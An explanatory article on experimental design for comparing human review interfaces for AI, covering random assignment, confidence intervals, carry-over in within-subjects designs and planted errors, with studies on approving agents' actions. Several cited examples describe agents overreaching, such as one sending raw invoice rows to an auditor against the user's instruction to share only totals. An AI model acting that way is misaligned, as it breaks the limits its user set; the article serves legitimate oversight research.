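# Comparing human review interfaces for AI with separate groups of participants: design, sample balance, group sizes and confounds

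## What an interface comparison tries to find out

Many AI systems depend on a person to catch their mistakes. Someone reads an answer before using it, or approves an action before an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as sending email or buying tickets) performs it. What that person can see and do when deciding depends on the review interface, the screen and controls they use to inspect the output and accept or reject it. In an interface comparison, researchers give different versions of the interface to different groups of participants acting as reviewers, and measure how well each group catches errors.

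This checking is a form of human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening to reduce risks sufficiently. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. According to the seminar, effective overseers need access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. An interface most directly affects access to the facts. The seminar's working group on evaluation stressed the value of comparative studies of oversight, such as comparisons of interface designs.

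### What reviewers do

Experimenters have to turn "oversight" into a task that someone can complete in a few minutes, such as checking a finished answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who used a web-browsing agent and then judged whether its result was right. This can be hard even when the display lists the agent's steps, as it did in this study. When participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result.

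In other experiments, people look for a faulty step in the AI's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 participants ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, pointed to the step where it went wrong.

Approving an agent's action differs from both, because the reviewer decides before the harm occurs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The reviewer should refuse, even though the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

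### Why the interface might change the result

In the invoice case, a prompt that shows only the pending action omits the one fact that matters, where the file's contents came from, and careful reading cannot make up for that. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe actions when they saw a bare prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's instructions and a full log of events.

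The way information is arranged may affect reviewers' judgments even when the facts stay the same. Another group in that study saw the log's contents reorganised around a short statement of the action's effects, and approved 24.2%. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning constant and changed its presentation. Participants judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with three interactive formats.

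A better-looking interface does not always lead to better decisions. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve participants found errors faster with a new interface but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce more material than people can meaningfully review, and that repeated approval requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. An interface that adds information could make this worse.

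Designers also have many options to choose from. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and compares them with five commercial agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires live supervision on sensitive sites and declines some tasks, while Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lets a person change an action's details before it runs. Designers can't reliably tell by intuition which of these works best, which is the main reason to run an experiment.

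### Forty reviewers and twelve cases

Suppose a company wants to choose between two screens for approving an agent's actions. One is a log of everything the agent has done, in chronological order. The other is a summary that states what effect the pending action would have and links to the evidence. The company recruits 40 reviewers, gives 20 the log and the other 20 the summary, and has all 40 judge the same 12 cases. A case can be an AI answer, a reasoning trace or, as here, a proposed action. Six cases are faulty, meaning the action breaks the user's instructions, and six are correct. Without the correct cases, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Nobody uses both screens, so practice with one cannot improve anyone's results with the other.

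The sizes are realistic: Hossain and colleagues also had 20 people per interface and 12 cases per person, although they compared four interfaces.

Each group in such an experiment is in a different condition, meaning one version of the interface together with everything else that its group experiences differently. If the summary group also watches a five-minute tutorial, the tutorial is part of the condition, and the company cannot attribute a better result to the screen alone. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people who supervised a simulated agent. One group approved or denied every action, another decided only the actions that an AI model had passed on to them, and the third wrote standing rules in advance. Contrary to expectation, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the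 agent's overreach than those who decided on every action. Writing rules also added a setup step and changed which prompts people saw later, so Yan compares the designs as wholes and does not attribute the result to any single feature.

### What random assignment does

A confound is a difference between the groups, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the imagined example of a finding that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. The link arises because wealthier and better-educated people own more bookshelves and also get better dental care. The company could introduce a confound by giving the summary to the first 20 people who sign up, because early volunteers may be keener or more experienced and might have caught more errors with either screen.

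Random assignment deals with this by letting chance alone decide who gets which interface. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* (Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2023) explains why in terms of potential outcomes. Before the experiment, each reviewer has two possible scores, one with the log and one with the summary. The effect of the interface on that reviewer is the difference between the two, but the experiment reveals only one. If chance decides which, neither the reviewer's skill nor their motivation can influence the choice. The log group's average then estimates what the summary group would have scored with the log, and vice versa. This works for known traits and for those nobody measured or thought of. A randomised comparison therefore permits the conclusion that the interface caused a difference, while a comparison of users who chose their own interface would not.

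The guarantee holds only on average, over many possible assignments. Any one assignment can be lopsided, especially a small one. Suppose 16 of the 40 reviewers have used AI agents before. An even split would put eight in each group. If the company randomly assigns the 40 people to two groups of 20, then about one time in ten, one group will get at least 11 of the experienced reviewers and the other at most five. Prior experience is a covariate, meaning a participant characteristic that researchers measure before assignment. An uneven covariate distorts the comparison only to the extent that it affects how well people catch errors, which experience quite plausibly does.

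Not all published studies meet this standard. Zhou and colleagues assigned participants at random. Yan did so at first, then placed all later recruits in the rule-writing group to even out the group sizes. Hossain and colleagues report 20 people per interface but do not describe assigning them at random.

### Reading the numbers

Each group has twenty reviewers who each judge six faulty cases, which gives 120 judgements per group. Suppose the log group rejects 78 of its faulty cases and the summary group rejects 90. Their detection rates, the shares of faulty cases they reject, are then 65% and 75%. The company needs to know how seriously to take this difference of 10 percentage points.

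That depends first on how much reviewers differ from one another. One may catch all six faulty actions and another only two. The standard deviation measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance between one reviewer's score and the group's average. Suppose it is 25 points in both groups, or one and a half cases out of six. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the company repeated the study with new reviewers. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that the standard deviation reflects the dispersion of the data, while the standard error indicates the precision of the mean. Recruiting more people makes the standard error smaller but leaves the spread between people about the same.

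```
Standard error of one group's average:  25 / √20 = 5.6 points
Standard error of the difference:       √(5.6² + 5.6²) = 7.9 points
95% confidence interval:                10 ± 2.02 × 7.9 = −6 to 26 points
Effect size (Cohen's d):                10 / 25 = 0.4
```

The confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, if the assumptions of the analysis hold. Here it runs from the summary being 6 points worse to its being 26 points better. The 95% describes the method: over many valid studies, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out. (A Bayesian credible interval does allow that reading, at the price of further assumptions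 about which effects were likely beforehand. Hossain and colleagues used one. Their adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals with the reorganised screen than with the log, with an interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more.)

The p-value in the example is about 0.21. If the screens were equally good and every other assumption of the analysis were correct, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would appear in about 21% of such studies. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this one is not. This does not mean that the screens are equally good, or that there is a 21% chance that they are. Such misreadings are common even among professionals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000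 participants and found persistent misunderstandings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which allows rough comparison between studies that measured different things. Hedges' g is nearly the same but corrects for small samples. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, g was −0.65 for the time taken to find errors and 0.18 for accuracy, so the new interface had a much larger estimated effect on speed than on correctness. Both measures must use the standard deviation, not the standard error. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a paper on errors in sports-science reviews, gives an example in which reviewers divided by the standard error and reported an effect of 14.1 instead of 3.1.

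Power is the probability that a planned study will yield a statistically significant result if a difference of a given size really exists. If the summary raised detection by 10 points, an experiment with 20 reviewers per group would have a power of only about 23%, so it would fail to produce a significant result about three times out of four.

### These people, other people, other cases

A difference of 10 points could be evidence for three claims, each of which needs different support. The most modest is that the summary helped these 40 people on these 12 cases. Random assignment supports this claim directly through a test that Lytsy and colleagues trace to the statistician Ronald Fisher. If the screen made no difference to anyone, each reviewer would have had the same score with either screen. A computer can therefore repeatedly split the 40 scores at random into two groups of 20 and count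 how often the gap is 10 points or more. The test requires no assumption about where the reviewers came from.

The company presumably also cares about the staff who will use the screen next year. The standard error and confidence interval apply to those staff only if the 40 reviewers resemble a random sample of them, and participants in these experiments seldom are one. Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and Yan paid US residents and excluded anyone who worked in software, so neither group tells us much about professional security reviewers. A study has internal validity if it identifies a causal effect in its own setting, and external validity if that effect carries over to other people and contexts. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use these standard terms in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, for which they interviewed 16 researchers about experiments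 on how AI affects human performance. They note that users' proficiency changes along with the technology, so a result may not carry over even to the same population later.

It is easier to overlook whether the summary would help on other cases, because a study can have plenty of reviewers and still very few cases. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-imaging experiments, points out that the items researchers show to participants are a sample, just as the participants are. Most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five other people, yet many routinely rely on equally small sets of items.

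In the example, the summary might raise detection by 30 points on the two of the six faulty actions where the problem lies in a file's origin and do nothing for the other four, and the average gain would still be 10 points. A workplace where such files were rare would see almost no benefit. Recruiting another 200 reviewers to judge the same 12 actions would not reveal this unless someone examined the cases separately. The results of Hossain and colleagues may fit this pattern. Reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions overall with the reorganised screen, but for violations that depended on several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Those numbers are too small to be conclusive. Zhou and colleagues used a broader pool of 500 solutions covering nine kinds of error, though all were answers to school mathematics problems.

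## Choosing separate groups or repeated use by the same people

The company in the example assigned a separate group of reviewers to each screen, which is called a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, all 40 people would have used both screens, judging some cases with the log and others with the summary.

The advantage of having everyone use both screens is that each person serves as their own comparison. Some reviewers are more careful than others, and with separate groups this variation obscures the effect of the screen. A careful person tends to be careful with both screens, so subtracting one of their scores from the other removes much of this variation. The drawback is that using the first screen can affect how people use the second.

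### The price of separate groups

The gain depends on the correlation between a person's two scores, written ρ (rho). It is 1 if the two scores rise and fall in perfect step from person to person, and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose that scores have the same standard deviation σ with either screen. The variance of a result is the square of its standard error, so two designs are equally precise when these variances match:

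```
Separate groups, N_B people in all, half on each screen:
  variance of the difference  = σ²/(N_B/2) + σ²/(N_B/2) = 4σ²/N_B

Same people on both screens, N_W people in all:
  variance of one person's difference  = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)
  variance of the average difference   = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N_W

Equal precision:
  4σ²/N_B = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N_W,  so  N_B/N_W = 2/(1 − ρ)
```

At ρ = 0.5, separate groups need four times as many people. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the same formula the other way round and explains that even when ρ is 0, a within-subjects study needs only half as many people, because each person supplies two scores. A positive correlation reduces the number further. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, cites simulations in which separate groups sometimes needed four to eight times as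 many people, which would correspond to correlations of 0.5 to 0.75.

For the company, with a standard deviation of 25 points and ρ = 0.5, the standard error would fall from 7.9 to 4.0 points if everyone used both versions. The confidence interval around a gain of 10 points would then run from 2 to 18, instead of from −6 to 26. According to Brysbaert (2019), in *How many participants do we have to include in properly powered experiments?*, a study in which everyone uses both versions needs just over 50 people to have 80% power for an effect of d = 0.4, the size in the example. By the formula, separate groups would need about 200 people in total.

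These figures overstate the advantage of the within-subjects design a little, because the formula counts people but not their time. It assumes that each person judges as many cases with each screen as a member of a separate group judges with one, which would mean 24 cases per reviewer. If reviewers have time for only 12, they see three faulty cases per screen instead of six, and luck has more influence on each score. If luck is the only reason the correlation is below 1, halving the number of cases doubles the variance due to luck, and the ratio drops from 2/(1 − ρ) to 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, separate groups would then need twice as many people instead of four times as many, and the company's standard error would be 5.6 points.

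### What reviewers take from one screen to the next

Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, divides the risks of testing the same people repeatedly into practice, sensitization and carry-over. Practice is the most familiar: reviewers get better as they learn the task, or worse as they tire, so the second interface they use has an advantage or handicap unrelated to its design.

Sensitization means that seeing both versions draws people's attention to the difference between them. They may then guess what the experimenter expects and act on it. In Greenwald's example, a study of lighting and productivity, workers notice the light changing. He suggests disguising the change, for instance by making it too gradual to notice. That is hardly possible with two screens that look different. A reviewer who moves from a plain log to a polished summary can easily guess which one the company hopes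 will do better, and may try harder with it.

Seeing more than one version can shift people's judgments considerably, even when they aren't trying to please the researcher. List describes a 2005 experiment by Gneezy in which people rated a car salesman's lie that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. The $250 lie was called very unfair by 36% of those who saw only that version but by 18% of those who saw both, presumably because it seemed mild compared with the $1,000 lie. A reviewer's sense of what is risky enough to reject could shift in the same way.

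Carry-over occurs when the effect of one condition persists while researchers measure another. A drug may leave traces in the blood, and a review interface may leave people with a way of checking. In the invoice case, people who read a summary stating where the file's contents came from learn that origin matters. When they get the log afterwards, they can look for the same fact, which the log also contains, so they do better with it than people who have never seen the summary.

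When the same people use both interfaces, what they learn from the first can improve their results with the second. This is especially likely when the first interface highlights a neglected kind of evidence or leads the reviewer through a fixed series of checks. The more people learn from it, the better they do with the other interface, and the smaller its own advantage appears. A larger font or a faster-loading page would affect later results much less.

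Medical researchers deal with carry-over by leaving a gap, called a washout period, long enough for the drug to clear. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that this is often not feasible in software research, because participants would have to unlearn a tool or technique. During a long gap, people may also drop out, or outside events may change their answers. Both were risks in one study that List discusses, where the two measurements were 10 to 11 months apart.

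### When changing the order fails

The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, in which half the participants use the log first and half use the summary first. This works well against simple practice effects, but less well against what participants learn from one interface and carry over to the other.

Suppose people new to the task have true detection rates of 65% with the log and 75% with the summary. Practice adds 4 points in the second half of the session, whichever screen they use then. People who use the summary first gain another 8 points when they switch to the log, but people who use the log first gain nothing extra when they switch to the summary.

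| Order | Log | Summary | Summary minus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, then summary | 65 | 75 + 4 = 79 | 14 |
| Summary, then log | 65 + 4 + 8 = 77 | 75 | −2 |
| Average of both orders | 71 | 77 | 6 |

The practice effect cancels out because each screen benefits from it in one of the two orders, but the carry-over remains, so the estimate is 6 points instead of 10. The carry-over would also have cancelled out if the log had taught people just as much about using the summary. Greenwald makes this point about drugs, noting that interference may run in only one direction, so counterbalancing is only a partial solution.

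It can also fail when an interface's effect depends on how much practice people have had. The summary might help newcomers a great deal but barely help people who have already judged a dozen cases, and the average over both orders would describe neither group. Greenwald therefore bases the choice of design on the level of practice the researcher cares about. He considers separate groups obligatory for studying people with minimal practice. To study experts, researchers can train everyone until their performance levels off and then have them use both versions.

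Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the two orders, but the check is weak. In the table, the two scores add up to 144 for people who had the log first and 152 for people who had the summary first. The 8-point gap is the carry-over. But this comparison is between different people, so it includes the variation that the design was meant to remove. With 20 people per order and 24 cases each, its standard error would be about 14 points, so the company would almost certainly miss the carry-over.

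Many researchers do not address carry-over in their analysis. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 software-engineering experiments in which every participant used every version, all from papers that cited guidelines on how to analyse such data. About 3% of the experiments included carry-over in their statistical model, and 35.8% handled practice and fatigue properly. The median experiment had 21 participants, so most would have had little chance of detecting carry-over even if the researchers had looked for it.

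### Two studies of people supervising agents

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, a display that turns a coding agent's steps into a diagram and marks failed actions in red. They compared it with the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the agent it was built on. Twenty people who had used coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions, one about each of ten recorded sessions. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the log.

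Each person saw five sessions in each format. The questionnaire had two counterbalanced versions, assigned at random, so that neither format got the easier sessions. The paper does not report the order of the two formats within a questionnaire, which matters for carry-over. Someone who had just seen failures marked in red might start looking for failures in the log, understating VibeTrace's advantage, or might lose patience with the log after seeing something better, overstating it. Participants also read an introduction to both interfaces first, so they could tell that the study was a comparison.

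Separate groups would have removed these doubts but made the estimate less precise. With ten people per format and the standard deviations that Yan and colleagues report (11.4 and 17.9 points), the confidence interval for the difference of 19 points would run from roughly 5 to 33, so an effect this large would probably still have been detected. The scores are coarse, though, since 95% and 76% correspond to 4.75 and 3.8 correct answers out of five. The paper also does not give the correlation between people's two scores, which Lakens recommends reporting, so readers cannot tell how much precision the repeated use added.

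The choice is harder with more conditions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates a web browser, in a study of 48 people. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but not with equally strong gains in how often people successfully intervened once such an action became visible.

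With separate groups, only 12 of the 48 people would use each strategy. If everyone uses all four, each strategy gets 48 scores, but there are 24 possible orders. A common solution is a Latin square, a set of four orders in which every condition appears once in each position. Twelve people could follow each order. In the example List prints, every condition also comes directly after every other condition exactly once, which spreads carry-over evenly across the pairs but doesn't remove it.

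Repeated use would affect the two outcomes in this study differently. Whether an agent attempts something problematic depends largely on the agent and its instructions, so a user's earlier experience should matter less. Spotting and stopping the action is a skill that users would carry from one strategy to the next. This would make the strategies look more alike on intervention than they are, which alone could produce a pattern like the one Chen and colleagues found. Separate groups would rule out this explanation, but 12 people per strategy is very few for measuring interventions, especially since people can only stop problematic actions that occur.

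### Compromises

One option is to have everyone use both screens in separate blocks and base the main conclusion on the first block alone. Nobody has used the other screen at that point, so the first block is itself a between-subjects experiment. List recommends this design because the first period remains informative even if the second is compromised. It works only if participants do not know that another screen is coming and the screens do not alternate from case to case.

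The first block is a much smaller study, however. If the company's 40 reviewers judged six cases with their first screen, the standard error would be about 9.7 points, compared with 7.9 in its original plan. List gives a small example from a study of the prices that sports-card dealers offered to men and women. In the first offers from six dealers, women paid $1.67 more on average. Across both offers from each dealer, the difference was $10. The dealers did not know they were in an experiment, so carry-over was unlikely. Reviewers will notice if their screen changes halfway through, and List advises great care with such designs.

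The company should also decide in advance which analysis counts. If it sees both results first, it can choose the one it likes, and the check for carry-over is too weak to justify preferring either.

Another option is to give each group a different interface but show every participant all the types of case. Hossain and colleagues used roughly this design in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee a programming agent. Every participant completed six tasks in two rounds. Each round contained one task without a defect, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect, in random order.

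This arrangement makes comparisons between types of case more precise, since each person's general carefulness cancels out. To see which types of case the interface helps with, the company could calculate the gap between each reviewer's detection rates for obvious and hidden violations, and check whether the gap is smaller in the summary group. The overall comparison of the two screens is no more precise, because it is still between different people. Cases can also influence one another, as a blatant defect may make people more careful on the next task. If both groups get the same cases in random order, this should not favour either screen, unless one of them makes the blatant defect easier to notice. Feedback is riskier. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* learned how they had done after each round, which could change how they checked in the second.

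To study approval fatigue or how quickly people learn a new screen, researchers can keep each person on one interface and measure them repeatedly. Greenwald recommends this combination of separate groups and repeated measurement to examine how an effect changes with practice.

### Which design to choose

A within-subjects design can be more accurate than separate groups even when there is carry-over. In the example with 8 points of carry-over, the within-subjects estimate is off by 4 points on average, but it has a smaller standard error. With 40 people and 12 cases each, its typical error from both sources is 6.9 points, against 7.9 for separate groups. Separate groups are more accurate only above about 80 people, or from about 20 if the carry-over is 16 points. However, the company doesn't know the size of the carry-over and cannot measure it well with so few people.

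A reasonable rule is to use separate groups if people could apply what they learn from one interface to the other, and if eventual users will have only one of the two. Most interfaces designed to improve checking meet the first condition because they work by pointing out things people would otherwise miss.

The same people can use both versions if the difference between them teaches participants nothing, for instance if only the size of the buttons changes. They should also use both if the question is which one they prefer, because people who have used only one can't compare them. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), 48 people monitored agents under two arrangements, and 81% preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. Greenwald adds that repeated use may be the more realistic design when people ordinarily meet several versions side by side, as when a reviewer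 switches between different companies' agents.

When separate groups are the right choice but suitable people are scarce, as with professional security reviewers, the company can have each person use both screens, one per block, and decide beforehand that the first block will be the main analysis. The second block then provides supporting evidence and may show whether people keep their new habits when they go back to the log.

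Separate groups seem the better choice because their main weakness is visible. A wide confidence interval shows that the study was too small, and recruiting more people narrows it. When the same people use more than one interface, carry-over biases the estimate without widening the interval, and recruiting more people does not remove the bias. The company's summary is meant to teach people where to look, and its staff will work with a single screen, so the company should keep its separate groups and plan for closer to 200 reviewers than 40.

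## Making the interfaces differ in one thing and the cases in none

Random assignment makes the groups of reviewers comparable, but not the screens and cases they receive. The company therefore has to build its conditions so that they differ only in the interface feature it wants to test.

### From one record to two screens

Agents rarely do the same thing twice, so if every reviewer supervised a live agent, some would face more mistakes than others. The company should run the agent beforehand, save a complete record of each run, and generate both screens from that record.

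Zhou and colleagues prepared each of their 500 mathematics solutions in four formats, with the same reasoning and the same mistake in each. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke each problem and its solution into tagged pieces: the facts in the problem, the reasoning steps, formulas, calculations, variables and final answer. Another tag marked the step that contained the error. The researchers wrote a template for each format that fixed the layout and controls, and a second model combined the tagged pieces with the template to make a web page.

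For the company, the record would list every event with its time, tool, files and recipient. The log template would print all the events in order, and the summary template would print the effect of the pending action with links to the events behind it. An ordinary program is safer than a language model for filling in the templates, because a model that writes thousands of pages may change a number in one version but not the other.

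The screens must not reveal which cases are faulty either. Whoever prepares the cases knows this, and that knowledge can leak into highlights and summaries that a real system could not have produced. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations for their new interface by hand, but based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. If they had used the true answers instead, they would have tested an interface that detected every error.

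*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments on how AI affects human performance, advises researchers to match layout, access to information and complexity of interaction across groups. The advice is meant for comparisons of people with and without AI, where a better-designed screen for one group could confound the results. In a study of the screen itself, the same advice applies to every part except the one under test. For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rebuilt the existing interface instead of using the original. Both versions they compared lacked the original's chat and live browser and had a new tool for magnifying screenshots.

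Instructions, training, time limits and pay are easier to equalise, though each can still cause problems. Both groups should read the same explanation of what counts as a violation, word for word, and practise on the same cases. If only the summary group's tutorial used the invoice example, that group would learn to check where files come from, whatever its screen looked like. Equal training time can still disadvantage the group with the more complicated screen. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found the new interface hard to learn, so the company should give both groups as much training as the harder screen requires.

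A tight time limit puts people at a disadvantage if their screen takes longer to read, while no limit lets one group catch more errors by spending longer. Either can be reasonable if it matches the workplace where the screen will be used and the company records how long people take. Everyone should get the same fee and the same bonus for correct decisions. If the company paid by the case, people on the slower screen would earn less per hour and have more reason to rush.

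### The same cases for everyone

The simplest design gives all reviewers the same 12 cases in random order. Neither interface then gets easier cases, but the result depends entirely on those 12. The alternative is to draw each reviewer's cases at random from a larger pool.

Zhou and colleagues drew each student's ten solutions at random from a pool of 500. With about 31 students per format, the average solution appeared 2.5 times overall and less than once per format, so the four groups mostly judged different solutions. To limit the resulting imbalance, the researchers gave every student one example of each of nine kinds of error and used only solutions with four to seven steps. Random draws favor no format on average, but one format can still get harder solutions by chance, which affects how many reviewers and cases a study needs.

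Pairing reviewers across the two groups and giving both members of a pair the same random set of cases avoids most of this problem. Suppose the company prepares 60 cases. It draws 12 at random for the first pair, then draws 12 from the full 60 again for the next pair. Each case then appears as often on one screen as on the other. With 200 reviewers, about 20 people would judge each case on each screen.

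The second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues lacked such matching. Twelve people tried three designs, and each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a right result. On the wrong results, participants judged about 15 of 23 correctly (65%) with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, and about 9 of 23 (39%) with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Since no task appeared with more than one design, a single unusually hard task could account for much of the gap. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out the imbalance and treat the study as exploratory. In their final study, they balanced the tasks across both interfaces.

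Even when every group sees the same cases, the average effect can hide a flaw in one of them. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, recommends plotting the effect separately for each item, mainly to reveal confounds. If the summary's entire advantage came from one case in which the log had cut off a long file name, the plot would show it. Data Colada argues that five to ten carefully chosen items are often enough for this purpose.

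### Planting errors

To score reviewers, the company has to know which cases are faulty. It cannot fully learn this from records of ordinary use, because nobody knows about the errors that everyone missed. Researchers therefore often plant errors in output they know to be correct.

Planting faults also lets the company make two versions of the same case. For example, it could take a run in which the agent sent the auditor only totals and edit the record so that the file contains raw rows. Half of each group would see the original and half the altered version. Reviewers then couldn't recognise faulty cases by an accidental feature, such as a longer list of steps.

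Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted either one wrong calculation or one false premise in each piece of reasoning they altered, and checked by hand that it contained no other error. *Tricky²* (2026) automates error planting in computer programs by prompting a model to add exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types, record where it is, and leave comments and formatting alone. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) uses a strong model, GPT-4o, to plant errors in data-science code, and also collects the mistakes that a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, makes while writing its own code. The weak model's mistakes are natural, but they may be easier to spot than those of the system that reviewers will eventually supervise.

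Planted errors can look convincing one by one and still be unrepresentative of real errors as a group. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human judges mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than real ones, at 4.27 on average against 3.78. But the two sets of errors differed. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of the model's errors and boundary mistakes another 21.9%, while 28.3% of the real programs went into a catch-all category because their errors were so diffuse.

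A study in which every faulty case has exactly one wrong step could favour a screen that shows one step at a time. Real agents also fail by leaving things out. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price in six of the twelve attempts and estimated one instead. Only three of the six participants involved noticed.

Using real mistakes also has a drawback, because people may disagree about what counts as one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used actual runs of the agent on tasks from AssistantBench, a collection of web tasks with known answers. They had to update some answers that had changed since AssistantBench was released. They had also meant to classify every result as right or wrong, but "insufficient information" was a defensible verdict for several, and one author had to decide which results those were.

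A sensible compromise is to collect real failures first, sort them by kind, and plant errors of those kinds in similar proportions. The company could also include a few of the original failures and check whether the screen that does better on the planted errors also does better on them.

The company also needs to know how hard its errors are to catch. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a small trial in which three people read a software specification with three planted errors. All three noticed an ethical problem, only the programmer among them spotted a security flaw, and nobody fully identified a logical contradiction. Errors that everybody or nobody catches with either screen cannot show which screen is better. The company should try its cases on a few people with both screens before dropping any, because people may catch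 an error with the summary that nobody catches with the log.

### One package against plain text

Zhou and colleagues controlled their cases closely, but their interfaces less so. They recruited 129 undergraduates through class announcements at two American universities and randomly assigned them to one of four formats. They excluded four people who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds per question, leaving 125. The students worked in a classroom with no time limit.

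| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text by a statistically significant margin on the first two measures, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The accuracy differences among the interactive formats were not significant.

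The interactive formats changed several things at once. All three put the problem in one panel and the solution in another, added a short summary of the known quantities, and gave each variable its own colour. The text and diagram versions also showed one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which includes a catalogue of design errors in behavioural experiments, calls this a "confounded manipulation". Any one of these features might have produced the whole gain, so the result supports the combination but no particular feature.

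Zhou and colleagues also asked students to rate the features. In the diagram group, 97% gave the step-by-step display a neutral or positive rating. These ratings don't establish how much the display helped, since nobody used the diagram without it. Comparisons among the interactive formats are fairer because those formats share most of their features. The diagram's lead over interactive text was only 5 points, which is weak evidence for diagrams themselves.

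A factorial design would separate the effects of the features. The company could test colours and a problem summary together by making four screens: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. If 50 people used each screen, 100 people with colours could be compared with 100 without, and the same 200 people could be regrouped to measure the effect of the summary. Finding out whether colours help more when the summary is present takes roughly four times as many people, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. If the company only wants to choose between two finished products, it can compare them without separating their features.

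The mix of cases is another weakness. Nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. An interface that only made people more suspicious would appear to improve accuracy, so sensitivity and readiness to reject need to be measured separately. The faulty-step results are less vulnerable to this problem, because someone who rejects blindly will seldom name the right step out of four to seven. The interactive formats improved this measure by 13 to 19 points, more than they improved accuracy.

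The authors explain that a balanced set would have needed nine correct solutions to match the nine kinds of error, and that 18 questions would have tired people. They could have kept to ten questions by giving each student five kinds of error, chosen at random, and five correct solutions. The groups as a whole would still have covered all nine kinds.

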